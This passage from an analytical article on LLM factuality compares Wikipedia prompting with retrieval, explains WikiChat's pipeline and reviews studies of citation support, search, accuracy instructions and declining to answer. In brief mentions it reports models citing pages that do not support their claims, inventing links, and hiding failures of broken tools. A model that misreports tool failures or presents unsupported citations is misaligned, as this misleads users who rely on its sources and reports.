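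Neither experiment attributed claims to Wikipedia, which would be a believable source for most general knowledge. Until someone tests that, a user checking a claim has good reason to leave out the supposed source at first. For example, "Who created Darth Vader, and what nationality is he?" contains no false claim or doubtful citation that could affect the model's answer.

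## Supplying the Wikipedia text, and permitting "I don't know"

Weller and colleagues listed the best retrieval results available at the time below their own, so we can roughly compare naming Wikipedia in the prompt with supplying its text.

| System | TriviaQA exact match | Natural Questions exact match | HotpotQA F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no instruction | 77.8 | 32.9 | 35.7 |
| ChatGPT, "Answer according to Wikipedia." | 78.8 | 34.8 | 36.6 |
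| Best retrieval system | 89.4 | 60.4 | 51.4 |

The retrieval results are 10.6 to 25.6 points higher than the results for naming Wikipedia in the prompt, but they come from Atlas, a different, fine-tuned model. Training on short-answer questions can teach a model the answer format that is counted as correct under exact match, while ChatGPT had to infer that format from its instructions. Weller and colleagues also copied the figures from the Atlas paper rather than running Atlas themselves, so the questions may not have been the same. A cleaner test would give one model the same questions with and without the articles.

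### How WikiChat works

Semnani, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *WikiChat*, came closer to that test by building a chatbot on GPT-4 and comparing it with GPT-4 alone. WikiChat takes seven steps to reply to a message:

1. The model writes a search query and notes whether the answer should be recent, from a particular year or from any time. A search engine returns three passages from Wikipedia.
2. The model summarises the relevant parts of the passages as bullet points.
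3. Separately, the model answers the message from memory.
4. The model splits this answer into single claims and rewrites each one to make sense by itself, for example by replacing "last year" with the year.
5. The search engine finds two passages for each claim. The model decides whether they support it, refute it or don't settle it, and the software keeps only supported claims.
6. The model drafts a reply from the bullet points and the surviving claims.
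7. The model criticises the draft for relevance, naturalness, repetition and errors of timing, then revises it.

If WikiChat's first five steps produce nothing relevant, the software skips the draft and gives the model "Sorry, I'm not sure" to reword. Declining to answer therefore doesn't depend on the model detecting that it lacks the answer.

On average, about a third of the claims the models made from memory failed the check. In the GPT-4 version of WikiChat, only 27% of the claims in the final replies came from the model's memory, and the rest came from the retrieved Wikipedia passages.

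Semnani and colleagues first tested it in conversations where GPT-4 played the user. They chose 20 popular topics, 20 obscure ones with fewer than 1,000 page views, and 20 from early 2023, after the models' training data ended. The table gives the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supported.

| Topics | GPT-4 alone | WikiChat on GPT-4 | WikiChat on LLaMA 7B | Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 94.9 | 98.8 | 95.2 | 90.6 |
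| Obscure | 56.0 | 94.6 | 87.1 | 86.5 |
| Recent | 47.5 | 98.5 | 90.9 | 89.4 |

WikiChat improved on GPT-4 by 38.6 points on obscure topics but by only 3.9 points on popular ones, where GPT-4 without retrieval also did better than Atlas. The LLaMA version of WikiChat, which uses a small model trained to imitate the GPT-4 version, beat GPT-4 alone by 31 points on obscure topics. For these topics, having the article matters more than having a larger model. GPT-4 alone was also prompted to act as a knowledge-oriented chatbot, but that role didn't make up for the missing text.

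The best-known result comes from a second experiment, in which 40 people each chose a recent topic and exchanged five messages with either WikiChat or GPT-4, without knowing which. Wikipedia supported 97.9% of WikiChat's claims and 42.9% of GPT-4's.

Semnani and colleagues got these figures by having GPT-4 break the replies into claims and using a search engine to find passages about each one. Crowd workers then judged whether the passages supported the claim. When the workers found too little information, the researchers searched the rest of Wikipedia themselves.

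This procedure measures agreement with Wikipedia, so it penalises true claims that Wikipedia doesn't contain and rewards mistakes copied from its articles. This favours WikiChat, which discards whatever it can't find in Wikipedia. The recent topics were also especially hard for GPT-4, which had no information about them. Its 94.9% on popular topics is a better guide to how it did on the questions people commonly ask.

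WikiChat scored higher than GPT-4 even though it made more claims per reply. In the simulated conversations, it made 3.6 claims per reply, of which 2.7% lacked support, or about one unsupported claim in every ten replies. GPT-4 made 2.5 claims per reply, of which 33.9% lacked support, or nearly one unsupported claim per reply.

The participants rated WikiChat only slightly higher than GPT-4, at 3.8 out of 5 compared with 3.4. Some of those who praised GPT-4 had received plausible false statements without noticing. Six people complained that WikiChat hadn't answered them directly, but Wikipedia didn't contain what they wanted. WikiChat also took 27 seconds per reply, compared with six for GPT-4, and at 2023 prices it cost about 20 cents per claim, compared with less than one cent.

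### Do the links support the sentences?

Chatbots that search the web also retrieve pages, and the links they attach to their answers usually exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that eight search-enabled models invented 4.8% of their links, far below the rates for references that models write from memory. For two "deep research" agents, which run many searches to write a long report, the rate was 10.7%. That average mostly reflects Google's agent, which gave 113 links per question and invented 13.3% of them, while OpenAI's gave 41 and invented 3.5%.

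A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. Checking this by hand is slow, so most studies use a language model instead. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time on whether a source supported a medical statement.

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied their method, SourceCheckup, to seven models and 800 medical questions. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, its sources did not support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

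Unless the answers were very short, these two figures suggest that the unsupported statements were concentrated in some of the answers. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of lacking support, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported, but more than half of GPT-4o's answers were. A reader who checks two or three statements in an answer may therefore learn something about the rest.

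*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, points out that a source can support a medical claim and still be unsuitable for the reader, for instance because it is out of date or describes a different group of patients.

The same problem appears in newer models and outside medicine. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models search the web and write reports with links. Software checked whether each link opened, and a language model judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. For seven of the models, the table gives the percentage of citations that passed.

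| Model | Link opens | Right topic | Supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

A reader who glances at a linked page will nearly always find something relevant, but for several of these models the page supports the claim only about half the time. The newer models aren't consistently better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2.

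Onweller and colleagues' method probably makes the last column look worse than it should. When a paragraph has one link at the end, their software applies it to every earlier sentence without a link, even those it wasn't meant to cover. The judge also saw only the first 5,000 characters of a page when deciding on its topic. If the same limit applied when it checked the facts, a claim drawn from further down a long article would have failed. The sample may also be smaller than it appears. Onweller and colleagues describe 130 questions, but the percentages of questions for which the models produced a usable report, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, are possible with 30 questions and not with 130.

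Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times two models could use their tools. With two uses, the cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With 150 uses, the figures fell to 17% and 58%. Onweller and colleagues conclude that too much information makes the models mix up their sources. A longer search may also lead a model to make more claims, and more detailed ones, which are harder to support. The scores for two uses may rest on very few citations, since GPT-5.4's exact score was 78.6%, which is what 11 out of 14 would give.

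Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and also ran their own tests. Depending on the system, 30% to 46% of all claims had support from the link directly after them. The rest include claims with no link after them, so they don't show how often links were wrong. Some of these unlinked claims had support from a link elsewhere in the answer. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% of all claims had support only from pages that the system had retrieved but not cited, which a reader can't find from the answer.

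At least 15% to 20% of claims had no support in any retrieved page, so they probably came from the model's memory. In ChatGPT's answers, a judge model rated these claims 2.84 out of 5 for factuality on average, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the link that followed them. An answer with many good links can therefore still contain statements from memory, which tend to be its least reliable part.

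### The same questions with search switched off

Amani and colleagues sent 1,000 real user prompts to four models from 2026 and let each model decide when to search. They then switched search off and repeated the prompts where a model had searched, to get closed-book answers. The table gives average factuality scores out of 5.

| Model | Prompts with a search | Those prompts, search on | Those prompts, search off | Other prompts, no search |
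|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |

Search improved factuality by 0.5 to 0.7 points for three of the models, but Claude did slightly better without it. If the last two columns are combined in proportion, search raises GPT-5.3-chat's average over all 1,000 prompts only from about 3.8 (closed-book) to 3.9, because the model seldom searched. DeepSeek's average rises from about 3.1 to about 3.4.

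The scores are rough. Each company's model had a different judge, such as GPT-4o-mini for OpenAI's and Claude Haiku 3.5 for Anthropic's, so the rows can't be used to rank the models. The judges are older than the models they graded and may have marked some recent facts as mistakes, which would hide part of the benefit of search. Their scores were within one point of human scores only 67% to 77% of the time, and two scores chosen at random would be that close 52% of the time.

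A score out of 5 also isn't an error rate. Fan and colleagues did measure an error rate, 60% for Claude Opus 4.5 without search, but they used deliberately difficult questions.

Adding "You use Wikipedia as your reference" to the prompt of a model with a search tool may not make it look anything up. In tests by Amani and colleagues, GPT-5.3-chat answered 86% of the prompts from memory. When they gave it the search instructions from o4-mini, an older OpenAI model that searches far more often, the number of prompts with a search rose only from 140 to 169. They didn't test a sentence that names Wikipedia. Even if the model did search, it might not find Wikipedia pages, since Reddit and YouTube were the most common sites in the results for ChatGPT and Grok.

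### Asking for accuracy

Unlike retrieval, an instruction to be accurate can only help with facts the model already has. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tested small 2024 versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral on TriviaQA and Natural Questions to see how often models get such facts wrong.

Simhi and colleagues first asked a model each question six times, with three worked examples in the prompt. Llama was right all six times on 66.0% of the TriviaQA questions and never right on 30.6%. On Natural Questions, the figures were 30.8% and 64.4%. They treated the first group as questions whose answers the model had learned and the second as questions whose answers it hadn't.

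They then asked the known questions again, with one worked example and a new opening. Some openings were instructions to be accurate, such as "Provide responses that are completely accurate and fact-based." Others were worded like ordinary requests, including one that called the model "a knowledgeable assistant" and told it not to speculate. A third kind described Bob, a weak student who needs only half marks to pass. The table gives the percentage of known questions that the models now got wrong.

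| Model and questions | Demand for accuracy | Ordinary request | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 5.3 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 4.9 | 4.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma, Natural Questions | 8.2 | 7.1 | 9.0 |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 11.9 | 10.6 | 13.9 |
| Mistral, Natural Questions | 9.7 | 9.2 | 12.3 |

Telling a model to be accurate produced fewer errors than telling it to play Bob, but the difference was never more than 2.7 points. In one case, Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal six times, but it answered "Arctic fox" after being told to be truthful and "meticulously accurate".

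The instruction may not have caused such errors, since the number of worked examples had also changed and any new wording can alter some answers. To isolate the instruction's effect, researchers would have to compare the same one-example prompt with and without it. This part of the experiment could reveal only losses, because it left out the questions that the models had always got wrong, some of which they might have answered correctly with the instruction.

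The results do suggest that there is little to gain. Llama knew the answers to 66.0% of the TriviaQA questions and got 5.3% of those wrong, which is 3.5% of all the questions. There were almost nine times as many questions that it never answered correctly. Six failures don't prove that a model lacks a fact, and when Simhi and colleagues adjusted the models' internal activations to favour true answers, 5% to 7% of the supposedly unknown answers became correct. But for most of the questions a model never answers correctly, it can improve without retrieval only by declining to answer.

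### Permission to decline

Chatbots don't seem to decline questions often by default. PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* reported on a study in which chatbots refused to answer only two of 250 questions on health subjects where misinformation is common.

Permission to decline accounted for much of GPT-3's gain in truthfulness under the helpful prompt. In Guo and colleagues' tests with broken tools, newer models hid fewer failures when told not to guess. Simhi and colleagues counted every answer that didn't match the reference as a hallucination, including "I'm not sure", so their results can't show the same benefit.

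Their figures do help to show how many right answers Llama might lose if it were permitted to say "I don't know". Suppose the permission made it decline half of the questions it never gets right and, by mistake, a tenth of those it always gets right (both rates are invented). On TriviaQA, Llama would give 15.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and 6.6 fewer right ones. If a wrong answer loses *c* points, as in the earlier worked example, the permission improves the score when *c* is above 6.6 ÷ 15.3, or 0.43. On Natural Questions, where Llama knows much less, it would give 32.2 fewer wrong answers and 3.1 fewer right ones, so *c* need only be above 0.10. The permission is therefore more useful on obscure subjects, where naming Wikipedia helps least.

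The same scoring gives a rule for single questions. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average and declining earns nothing. The model should answer only if

> p > c ÷ (1 + c)

If the penalty for a wrong answer is four times the reward for a right one, the model should answer only when *p* is above 0.8. "Answer only if you are at least 80% confident" sets this threshold, while "Say so if you are not sure" leaves the model to choose it. Both instructions work only as well as the model can judge its own confidence. Simhi and colleagues found that their models were sometimes highly certain of a wrong answer even when they could give the right one, and neither instruction would give a model reason to decline in such cases.
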